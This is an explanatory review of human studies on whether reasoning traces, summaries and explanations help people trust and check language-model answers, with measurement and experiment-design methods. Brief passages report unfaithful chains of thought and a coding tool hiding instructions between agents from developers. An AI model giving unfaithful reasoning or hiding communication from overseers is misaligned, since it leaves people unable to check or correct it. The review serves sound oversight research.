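# Do auditable reasoning records help people trust and check language-model outputs? The evidence from human studies

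## What is an auditable reasoning record, and what is it meant to do for its reader?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often display an account of how they reached an answer alongside the answer. A reasoning record is any such account that a reader could inspect, whether it is the model's own working, a summary of it, or a justification produced afterwards. A record is auditable to the extent that a given reader can use it to establish that the answer, or a step toward it, is wrong. Companies and researchers offer these records partly on the promise that people who can see the reasoning will know better when to believe the output. Most experiments that test this promise directly on human participants date from 2025 and 2026.

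Take a parent who asks a model how much of a medicine a child should have in a day. The child weighs 20 kg, the doctor has prescribed 15 mg per kilogram four times a day, and the syrup contains 120 mg of the drug in every 5 ml. The model's answer is 60 ml, with six steps beside it:

1. The child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg.
2. One dose is therefore 20 × 15 = 300 mg.
3. The syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml, which is 20 mg per ml.
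4. One dose is therefore 300 ÷ 20 = 15 ml.
5. The child takes four doses a day.
6. The daily total is 4 × 15 = 60 ml.

Step 3 is false. The syrup contains 24 mg per ml, so a dose is 12.5 ml and the daily total is 50 ml. Every later step follows correctly from step 3, and a parent who measures out 15 ml gives the child 20% too much.

The parent might now redo the division and catch the slip. Or the parent might read all six lines, miss the error, and measure out the dose with more confidence than a bare "60 ml" would have given. A third possibility is that the parent sees that there is working and does not read it. The record is the same in all three cases and contains everything a reader needs to find the error. Whether it helps depends on how often people who see it check the working and catch the error, compared with how often people in an answer-only condition, who see only the 60 ml,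 catch it.

### The kinds of record, and what commercial systems show

The fullest record is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model generates before its final answer. For the syrup question, the trace might run to several pages, with false starts and repeated checks. The reader would have to find the faulty division in it.

A reasoning summary is a shorter rewrite of the trace. "I worked out the dose by weight, converted it using the strength of the syrup and multiplied by four" is a fair summary of the six steps, but it is useless for catching the mistake because it omits the figure of 20 mg per ml. A summary that kept the figure would be nearly as easy to check as the full list.

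Post-hoc explanations are written after the answer is fixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave one model's answers to a second model and prompted it to argue for each one. They also tried a two-sided version, with arguments for and against. The one-sided version has an obvious weakness, because if the answer it receives is 60 ml, the second model is asked to argue for 60 ml whether or not that is correct.

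Other records present the reasoning in a different form. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from its "representation", the arrangement that the user sees. They compare six representations, including a direct answer, a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a breakdown into smaller problems. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) covers interactive versions, including a graph, with playback controls that let readers go through the reasoning at their own pace. A list of sources is another kind of record, which directs the reader outside the model's text. A link to the medicine's leaflet would confirm that 5 ml contains 120 mg, but it would not reveal the error in the division.

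Few customers of the large American AI companies see a raw trace. OpenAI says it does not expose its models' raw reasoning, and its API returns a summary only on request. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model from the one answering the question writes the summary. The newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. In mid-2026, Google's Gemini API returned only the final output by default, with summaries as an option, according to *Gemini thinking*. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, encrypts the reasoning and offers summaries for Grok 4.7, according to its *Reasoning* page. The exception is the Chinese company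 DeepSeek, whose API returns the chain of thought in a field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* page.

These pages describe what a developer's program receives. The developer decides what to show the reader, so one application may display a summary of the reasoning while another, using the same model, displays nothing. An experiment on raw traces is closer to what DeepSeek's users see than to what OpenAI's or Anthropic's users see.

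Even among reasoning summaries, auditability varies a great deal. In OpenAI's sample for developers, the question is the capital of France, and the summary consists of a remark that Paris is a well-known fact, followed by intentions about tone and brevity. A reader who did not know the answer could not use this summary to check it. SpaceXSI's sample concerns a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff, and its summary includes the working (the square of the final speed is 900 + 2 × 10 × 45 = 1800, so the speed is about 42.4 metres per second). Anyone who knows school physics can redo this calculation. The questions differ too much for these samples to support a comparison of the two companies.

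### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the reader's belief that the output or the system can be depended on. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the output or acting on it. The two usually occur together, but a parent at two in the morning, with no pharmacist to ask, may doubt the 60 ml figure and use it anyway. Another parent may believe the figure and still phone someone because the patient is a child.

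Trustworthiness is whatever about the system would make trust in it correct. For the syrup question, it depends mostly on how often the model gets problems of this sort right. Reading the six steps doesn't change that rate. A record can only move the reader's trust closer to it or further away.

Researchers use words such as "trust" and "reliance" differently, so what a study measured matters more than what it called the measure. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants rate their trust in the information and in the system after each answer, and separately decide whether to accept the answer. Lim and colleagues report a "reliance" score, which is participants' rating of how far they would rely on the reasoning if they had a decision to make. This is a stated intention, which is closer to trust than to behaviour. Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to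 mean the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged correct. This measure is based on judgements about particular answers and doesn't include any rating of trust.

### Checking the answer and checking the process

People can put a record to two quite different uses, and each use demands something different of the record.

To check the answer, the reader needs a record with steps that can be tested against arithmetic, a leaflet or general knowledge. The steps need not be the ones the model actually went through. Even if the 60 ml came from some internal computation unrelated to the six lines, the division in step 3 would still be wrong, and a parent who noticed the error would have good reason to reject the answer. Readers treat a mathematical proof the same way, since its validity does not depend on how the mathematician found it. Lim and colleagues take this position explicitly,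 setting aside whether a trace reveals how the model reasoned and asking whether its presentation helps people inspect the output. They also point out that an error can be hard to locate even in a faithful and detailed trace.

Checking the process sets a stricter requirement: the record must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the decision. Researchers have found chains of thought that were not faithful. A bank that sorts loan applications with a model, for example, may want to know whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision. A record that mentions only income and debts answers that question only if it is faithful. Developers who supervise coding agents have a similar interest in the process, but they can now see less of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, OpenAI's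 coding tool has hidden from developers the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents.

Readers easily move from the first use to the second. Palod and colleagues observe that people often take traces for "provenance explanations", or accounts of where the answer came from. For example, in *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported using Gemini's raw traces to catch the model's misreadings of a request. The user considered the traces more honest than the final output and complained that with summaries one could only guess. A misreading in the trace is a useful warning even if the trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but the belief that the trace shows what the model "truly thinks" requires it to be faithful.

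Reasoning can contain a false step and still reach a correct answer, which complicates matters even for a reader who only wants to check the answer. Sun and colleagues' materials include the question of whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answers no, but the flawed version of its reasoning places Miami in California and then, a sentence later, on the Atlantic. A careful reader will notice the error. If that reader then rejects the answer, the result is a false alarm, the rejection of a correct output. One participant described this policy of not trusting an answer once a step looks wrong. It is sensible as a general habit, but it is not the same skill as telling right answers from wrong ones.

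### Two claims and four outcomes

Reasoning records are supposed to raise readers' trust and to help them catch errors, which means rejecting more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. Advocates tend to treat these two effects as one, as if a reader who trusts more must have checked more. A record could have both effects, either one alone, or neither.

| | Error-catching improves | Error-catching does not improve |
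|---|---|---|
| **Trust rises** | The promise holds: readers believe more and have better grounds for it | Readers accept more of everything, wrong answers included |
| **Trust does not rise** | Readers judge better without growing fonder of the system | Readers have spent time on the record for nothing |

The outcome in the bottom left cell is underrated. A record that exposes a model's mistakes may well lower trust, which is a success if the model makes many mistakes. The outcome in the bottom right cell is wasted effort but mostly harmless.

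A record is dangerous when it makes readers more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader without a record accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The reader then accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If a record raises both rates to 90%, the reader accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. That is four more errors than before, and the reader is also more confident in the wrong answers.

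However, the same reader also accepted sixteen more right answers, so the number of correct judgements rose from 62 to 74. This is a net benefit where mistakes do little harm. It becomes a net loss once accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, which is surely the case for drug doses. The gain also doesn't depend on the contents of the record. A single line stating that the model is right four times out of five could have had the same effect, with less to read and no false impression that anyone had checked anything.

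That false impression is itself harmful, because a reader who feels that the checking is done has less reason to look elsewhere. Sun and colleagues warn that reasoning which raises confidence without improving the output may discourage people from verifying facts independently. Their participants said they used the reasoning mainly to audit answers, and some described going through it step by step, but these are self-reports, and it would take an experiment to find out whether people do this. Preferences are no more reliable as a guide. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the formats that the 50 participants liked best were not the ones they checked best with. A company that chose its display by asking customers what they found helpful could therefore end up in the top right cell and get only positive feedback. Palod and colleagues use the phrase "persuasive but not informative" for records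 of this kind, including the traces and one-sided explanations in their own study, which had 25 participants in each condition.

### From automation to fluent explanation

Concern about misplaced trust in machines is older than language models. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Operators misuse a system when they trust it beyond its capabilities, and leave a useful one switched off when they trust it too little. On this view, more trust is not in itself an achievement, a point that researchers studying explanation later had to relearn.

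Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible, started from a different problem. Its typical system performed one narrow task expertly and reliably, but was opaque. Palod and colleagues describe the field's goal as winning users' trust in a system that could not communicate in their language. The explanations were technical as well. Methods such as LIME and SHAP, which Sun and colleagues give as examples, score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right.

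Engineers once had to build a tool to get any explanation out of a system. Language models produce explanations in ordinary prose with no extra effort from anyone, but nothing guarantees that those explanations are correct or faithful. A model can write six fluent steps that lead to 60 ml as easily as six that lead to 50 ml.

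## How can trust and error-catching be measured?

An experimenter can show the six-line dose calculation to a hundred parents and ask how much they trust it, count how many accept the 60 ml dose, or ask them to identify the wrong line. These measures can give contradictory results, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) introduced the best-known trust scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal version followed in 2000. They developed it for automated machinery. Respondents rate twelve statements, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". The scale treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension.

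Researchers have used the scale far more than they have tested it. According to *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires, the developers tested single words but published full statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. They also did not report testing the scale's validity by checking scores against some other sign of trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale skews ratings upwards. This matters more when researchers claim that people trust a system than when they compare two groups who fill in the same form.

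Newer scales split trust into parts, such as how well people feel they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Some experiments only ask people how much they agree with one statement. These measures can show whether records increase trust, but not whether the trust is deserved. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use a model's help to solve ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.61 among those who saw only GPT-5's answers and 3.83 among those who also saw a summary of its reasoning. The two groups solved an average of 6.18 and 6.11 problems, respectively.

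*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether ratings predict performance. Participants judged from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended answers, 75% of which were correct. The 65 people in the main group saw a different kind of explanation in each half of the session. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates it classed as similar.

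Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with the similar plates), and 63% preferred the lists. When the AI's recommendation was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists.

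The trust ratings were still partly informative. People who saw explanations of either kind reported more trust than the 19 who saw recommendations alone (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). A researcher relying only on trust ratings would have been right to include explanations but would have chosen the wrong kind. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, and photographs of food are very different from pages of model-written reasoning. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

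They also ran a version, with 183 people, in which participants knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. Researchers often use this sort of task as a stand-in for real decisions. Participants trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40) and predicted equally well with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal probably happened because participants had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but could skip it when judging a meal themselves.

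Ratings of helpfulness have a similar weakness, because high ratings can go with poor judgement. When participants in the study by Palod and colleagues called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the model's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong, so these figures don't show that finding a trace unhelpful improves judgement.

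### Stated intentions

An experimenter might get a little closer to behaviour by asking about intentions, such as whether the parent would use the 60 ml figure or check it first. But saying "I would check" is easier than checking, which takes time and perhaps a phone call. Saying "I would use it" is ambiguous, because the parent may already have redone the division or may have found six tidy steps reassuring.

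*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's self-reported trust and intentions with their behaviour. People with higher scores on the trust and intentions scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with scores accounting for about 18% of the variation. The scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system. Self-reports therefore give some information about behaviour, but a study that collects only self-reports misses most of the variation in what people do.

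### Acceptance, detection and false alarms

The acceptance rate measures reliance directly, but it doesn't show alone whether that reliance is well placed. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the answer-only group and the group that read arguments for and against each answer both accepted 57.3% of all answers. But the answer-only group accepted more of the wrong answers, 54% compared with 47%.

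To see this difference, the experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong and count two rates separately. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Psychologists combine the two with formulas from signal detection theory, which deals with how well observers pick out a signal from noise. In this case the signal is a wrong output, and rejecting it is the response:

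d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas assume that the reader feels some suspicion of every output, usually more if the output is wrong, and rejects any output when that suspicion passes a personal cut-off. If suspicion of correct outputs and suspicion of wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, d′ (sensitivity) is the distance between their peaks. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reader leans towards accepting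 outputs, and a negative c towards rejecting them.

Suppose two groups each judge 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs. Group A sees only the answers, and group B also sees a reasoning record.

| | Group A (answer only) | Group B (with record) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Outputs judged rightly | 55% | 55% |
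| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Response bias, c | 0.13 | 0.68 |

For group A, z(50%) is 0 and z(40%) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 0.25. For group B, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84, which gives 0.32. This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with this many judgements. With the record, people are about as able as before to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, but much more willing to accept either. A group that rejected 70 of the wrong outputs and only 20 of the correct ones would have a d′ of 1.37 and judge 75% of the outputs correctly.

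A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. Each participant in the study by Palod and colleagues judged only four wrong answers, so anyone who caught all four would have no usable d′. Researchers deal with this by pooling many people's judgements, which hides the differences between them, or by replacing extreme rates with slightly less extreme ones.

### Why "false trust" depends on the model

The false-trust figure in the study by Palod and colleagues is this ratio:

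false trust = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

Group B accepted 150 outputs, of which 70 were wrong, so its false trust is 47%. Now suppose the same people use a better model, which is wrong one time in ten, and still accept 80% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, they accept 72 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so false trust drops to 9% even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

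It is useful to compare false trust with the model's own error rate, which is the false trust of someone who accepts every answer without looking. Group B's false trust was 47% when such a person's would be 50%, and 9% when it would be 10%, so the group's judgement added very little in either case. Comparing false trust is fair between groups within one experiment, where they all see the same mix of right and wrong answers, but not across experiments with different mixes. The figure also shouldn't be quoted as the risk to users of a real product. Palod and colleagues point out that a reader can also keep false trust low by rejecting nearly everything.

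The share of outputs that people judge correctly also depends on how often the model is wrong. Groups A and B both score 55% when half the outputs are wrong, but they would score 59% and 75% if a tenth were wrong, even though the record has not helped anyone spot errors.

Machine-learning papers often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, or 100% minus false trust, so like false trust it depends on the model. Recall is the share of correct outputs that people accept, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so a reader who accepts everything has 100% recall.

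### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

Detection and false-alarm rates suit a reader who inspects a finished answer. In many tasks, though, people already have an opinion when the advice arrives. If the AI then agrees with them, their "acceptance" may have nothing to do with the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording an initial decision, giving the advice, and then recording a final decision. They set aside every case in which the advice merely confirms the initial decision and calculate two ratios from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words come to this:

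- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person starts out wrong and receives correct advice, the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person starts out right and receives wrong advice, the share in which the person ends up right.

If someone first answers 20 problems wrong, then gets correct AI advice on all of them and switches to the correct answer on 12, their relative AI reliance is 60%. If they first answer 10 other problems right, then get wrong advice and keep their answer on 7, their relative self-reliance is 70%. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a person who always ignores it scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

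Reporting both ratios matters because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise (the reduction was between 1.0% and 24.6%), but averaging the two ratios would have hidden these opposite effects.

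*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a pooled figure can make explanations look more helpful than they are. Adding explanations raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

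Researchers use different names for the same outcomes. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and follows it shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Comparing studies therefore requires the underlying counts of each outcome.

The two-ratio method also has a limit for studying reasoning records. It needs an initial answer, and the parent with the syrup may not have one. Asking for one can change the result, since people who commit to an answer first may make better decisions than they otherwise would.

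### Confidence and calibration

A reader who misses an error is at less risk if they still have some doubt. Researchers can check for this doubt with calibration measures, which compare people's confidence with how often they are right. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants after every problem how confident they were in their own response, and report several calibration measures.

The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when people are overconfident. The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over problems. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The area under the confidence curve, which Fernandes and colleagues call AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly picked right response had a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties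 counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about whether a response is right, and 1 if every right response has a higher rating than every wrong one.

Suppose Anna and Ben each get six problems out of ten right. Anna says she is 60% confident every time. Her confidence matches her overall accuracy, so confidence minus accuracy is zero, and her Brier score is 0.24. But the area under her curve is 0.5, because she is equally confident in her right and wrong responses. Ben says 100% for his six right responses and 90% for his four wrong ones. He is overconfident by 36 points and his Brier score is 0.32, but the area under his curve is a perfect 1, because he is more confident in every right response than in any wrong one.

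| Fernandes and colleagues' averages | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

All three groups had a worse average Brier score than someone would get by leaving the confidence slider in the middle throughout. The areas didn't differ reliably between groups, so there is no sign that any format changed how well people could sense which responses were wrong. The full-trace group was the most overconfident, and it exceeded the answer-only group because it was less accurate (55% against 62%). Average confidence, which is the first row plus accuracy, was about 81% in both groups. The full traces also came from a different model and appeared before the answer, which stayed hidden behind a button, so the traces themselves may not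 have caused the lower accuracy.

### Finding the faulty step and getting the task right

A parent can reject the 60 ml figure for a bad reason, such as thinking it looks like a lot of syrup or misreading the number of doses. If a study only counts rejections, this parent scores the same as one who redid the division. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking which step is wrong, so error localisation is the most direct evidence that someone used the record to find the mistake.

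Error localisation needs careful scoring. A random guess among six steps will be right one time in six, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand how to score a parent who names step 4, where the false concentration first produces a wrong dose. Some of the records must also be sound, or participants will learn that there is always an error to find. Localisation can't show that a record is better than a bare answer, because an answer-only group has no steps to name. It also shares a weakness with the prediction task that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Participants told to find an error will read the record closely, which people at home may not do.

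Final task accuracy is the closest of these measures to what people want from a model, which is to end up with the right answer. Unlike error detection, it also depends on whether people can correct the error, since a parent who rejects 60 ml still has to arrive at 50 ml. But it combines the effects of the model's quality, the person's skill and the record. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the models got five of the ten problems right and the answer-only participants got just over six, so people contributed something themselves. The summary group's nearly identical score could mean that the summaries had no effect, or that people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones and the two effects cancelled out. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are needed to tell which happened.

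### Auditability as rated and as demonstrated

Some recent papers describe records as auditable based on ratings, without asking anyone to catch an error. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of altering a model's output to make it harder for others to train their own models on it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the altered reasoning traces to assess whether they would still be useful to a person. Scores ranged from 1 (no auditable reasoning) to 5 (every step identifiable, relevant and checkable). One human rater scored 30 traces with the same rubric, and agreement with the model's scores was good (weighted kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

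The syrup calculation would probably get a 5, because its steps are easy to pick out, they are all relevant to the answer, and a parent could check each one. But step 3 is false, and the score would be the same even if every parent missed the error. A low score is more informative, because nobody could audit a trace like the one Allouah and colleagues print, which breaks down into one word repeated over and over.

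In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a filter that labels requests to a model, and the model's responses, as harmful or harmless. A separate component writes an explanation of the label when an auditor wants one. A model acting as judge rated up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable. People who evaluated 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with the judge's verdict on acceptability 94.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria as people would, but no auditor tried to overturn a wrong label, so the study provides no evidence that acceptable explanations help with that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fluent explanations can support incorrect decisions, and give an example.

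Their results also suggest that acceptability is an undemanding standard. They trained one version of the explaining component on the conversation text alone, without access to the filter's internal states. The judge still found 83.75% of its explanations acceptable, only three or four percentage points lower than with that access.

Scores like these don't show whether a parent or an auditor would read the steps, or would have the knowledge and time to check them. They also don't show whether records that lead to wrong answers score lower than records that lead to right ones. If the records behind wrong answers don't score lower, a reader who accepted answers because their records scored high would catch no more errors than before.

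## How is an experiment on reasoning records built?

In the simplest experiment, researchers collect model answers, some right and some wrong, and show them to two groups of people. One group also sees a reasoning record. The researchers then compare how many wrong and right answers each group rejects. If the groups differ, the record may be the cause, but the difference may also come from the choice of readers, the choice of errors or what the other group saw instead.

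### Readers and tasks

A pharmacist who sees "60 ml" can work out the dose and reject the answer with or without the six steps. An experiment on pharmacists would probably find that the record makes no difference, but that wouldn't tell us whether it helps parents. A reader who can't convert milligrams to millilitres can't test any of the steps, and can judge the record only by its length, its order and how sure it sounds. An experiment on these readers can show that a record persuades people, but if they miss the errors, other readers might still have been able to use the record to find them.

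Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so they recruited people who had finished secondary school and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with time, or couldn't solve the problem. This question is easy to add and lets researchers analyse the groups separately. Without a reasoning record, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem.

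Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also chose hard tasks, so that participants would have a reason to look at the AI's help. They ran three experiments on university students, two with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the American law school test. In the second experiment, students working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles. By contrast, one of Lim and colleagues' three task sets was multi-step arithmetic, which many participants could probably have redone without reading the record. Task difficulty determines whether an experiment can show what records do for people who depend on them or for people checking work they understand well.

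### Natural and injected errors

Researchers can use answers that a model got wrong, or add errors to correct ones. Palod and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, and Fernandes and colleagues all used the models' own mistakes, which are the kind users encounter. These mistakes vary from record to record. One record may contain an arithmetic error, another a misread question, and a third several errors with no agreed starting point. Models also tend to fail on harder problems, so a reader who rejects more wrong answers than right ones may be reacting to the question's difficulty. If both groups of readers judge the same questions, difficulty can't explain a difference between the groups, but it can still inflate the d′ of each.

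Lim and colleagues needed comparable errors in records of several formats, but naturally occurring mistakes rarely match across formats. They began with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. They then put errors into records for nine of these problems. Each of the 42 damaged records contained one hand-checked error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Because the researchers knew where each error was, they could easily score whether people located it. But the method selects problems that the model handles well, so people look for mistakes where the model may seldom make them.

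Injected errors may also be easier to spot, depending on how the experimenter inserts them. Suppose the syrup record is correct at first, and someone changes only step 3, from 24 mg per ml to 20. Step 4 still reads 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 ml, so a reader can see the mismatch without calculating anything. If the experimenter instead carries the error through to a final answer of 60 ml, the later steps are consistent with step 3, and the reader has to redo the division in step 3 to find the error. A high detection rate on the first version shows only that people notice contradictions between lines, which is much easier than checking the calculation.

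### How often the model is wrong

Half the answers were wrong in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, as were 40% in the second and third experiments by Cohen and colleagues. The researchers used this many wrong answers so that each participant would have several chances to catch one. Someone who judges eight answers, half of them wrong, has four chances. If only one answer in twenty were wrong, that person would have to judge 80 to have as many. Palod and colleagues add that every kind of record appears to work when the model is nearly always right.

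When half the answers in an experiment are wrong, participants have good reason to look for errors. Their detection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors people would catch in a product that seldom fails. The comparison between groups is more reliable because both groups see the same number of errors, although the effect of a record might still differ between alert and relaxed readers.

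What participants are told about the model's accuracy can also affect how carefully they check its answers. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the screen gave the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, a rough average for two systems. One had scored 87.9% on its test data, and the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had solved 10 of the experiment's 16 puzzles (62.5%). Participants judging Claude's answers therefore saw a figure that was too high.

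### What the other group sees

Comparing a record with the bare answer can help a company decide whether to show the record, but it doesn't show why the record helped or harmed. The record adds information, adds text that looks like reasoning, and keeps people on the page for longer. To separate these effects, researchers need two more groups of participants.

One group sees a placebo record, which looks like reasoning but carries no information about whether the answer is right. The idea comes from a study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. For a five-page request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

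Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, recount this study and apply its idea to software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. For lunch the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Groups of ten are too small to establish an effect, and Eiband and colleagues only describe their results. They conclude that researchers should consider using a placebo as a baseline, because without one it isn't possible to attribute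 an explanation's effect to its content.

Believing that an AI is helping can affect people's performance as well as their trust. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance.

For the syrup question, a placebo might read: "The dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup. I took both into account, worked out the amount for one dose and then added up the doses for the day. This gives 60 ml." It should match the real record in length, layout and tone. It should also be equally convincing beside right and wrong answers. To test this, the experimenter can remove the question and answer and ask a separate group to guess from the placebo text alone which answers are wrong. The group should do no better than chance.

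The other extra group gets no record but spends as long checking the answer as the record group does. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues took 43 minutes on average with answers only, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. Some of the extra time went on additional questions about the reasoning, but some probably went on reading and thinking. If a record improves detection, the extra time may be the reason. To test this, an experimenter can give each person in the equal-time group the problem, the answer, a calculator and as much time as someone in the record group took on the same question. A parent who spends those two minutes recalculating the dose from the label may do better than one who spends them reading a six-line record.

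Participants in the time-matched group need something useful to do during the enforced wait, because waiting isn't the same as checking. If they can only look at "60 ml", the comparison will make the record seem more helpful than it is.

| Compared with | If people catch more errors with the record, it follows that |
|---|---|
| Answer only | showing the record helps, whether by its content, its look or the time it takes |
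| Placebo record | the content of the record helps, beyond the look of reasoning |
| Equal time without a record | the record is a better use of that time than checking by other means |

### Separate groups, repeated measures and staged reveal

In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one kind of display, so experience with one display can't affect how they respond to another. But people vary widely in skill and care, so the study needs large groups for these differences to average out.

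In a within-subjects design, every participant sees every display, so each serves as their own comparison and the study needs fewer people. Lim and colleagues used this design, showing the six formats of each problem in random order. Its weakness is that people learn as they go, so someone who has just read a correct solution will more easily spot an error in the next version of the same problem. Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly across the formats, but detection rates are still higher than if readers saw each problem only once. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a different problem for each format and rotating the pairings between people, though other order effects remain. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants who began with explanations from a language model were right 43% of the time early on, compared with 20% for those who began with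 heatmaps, though the sample was small.

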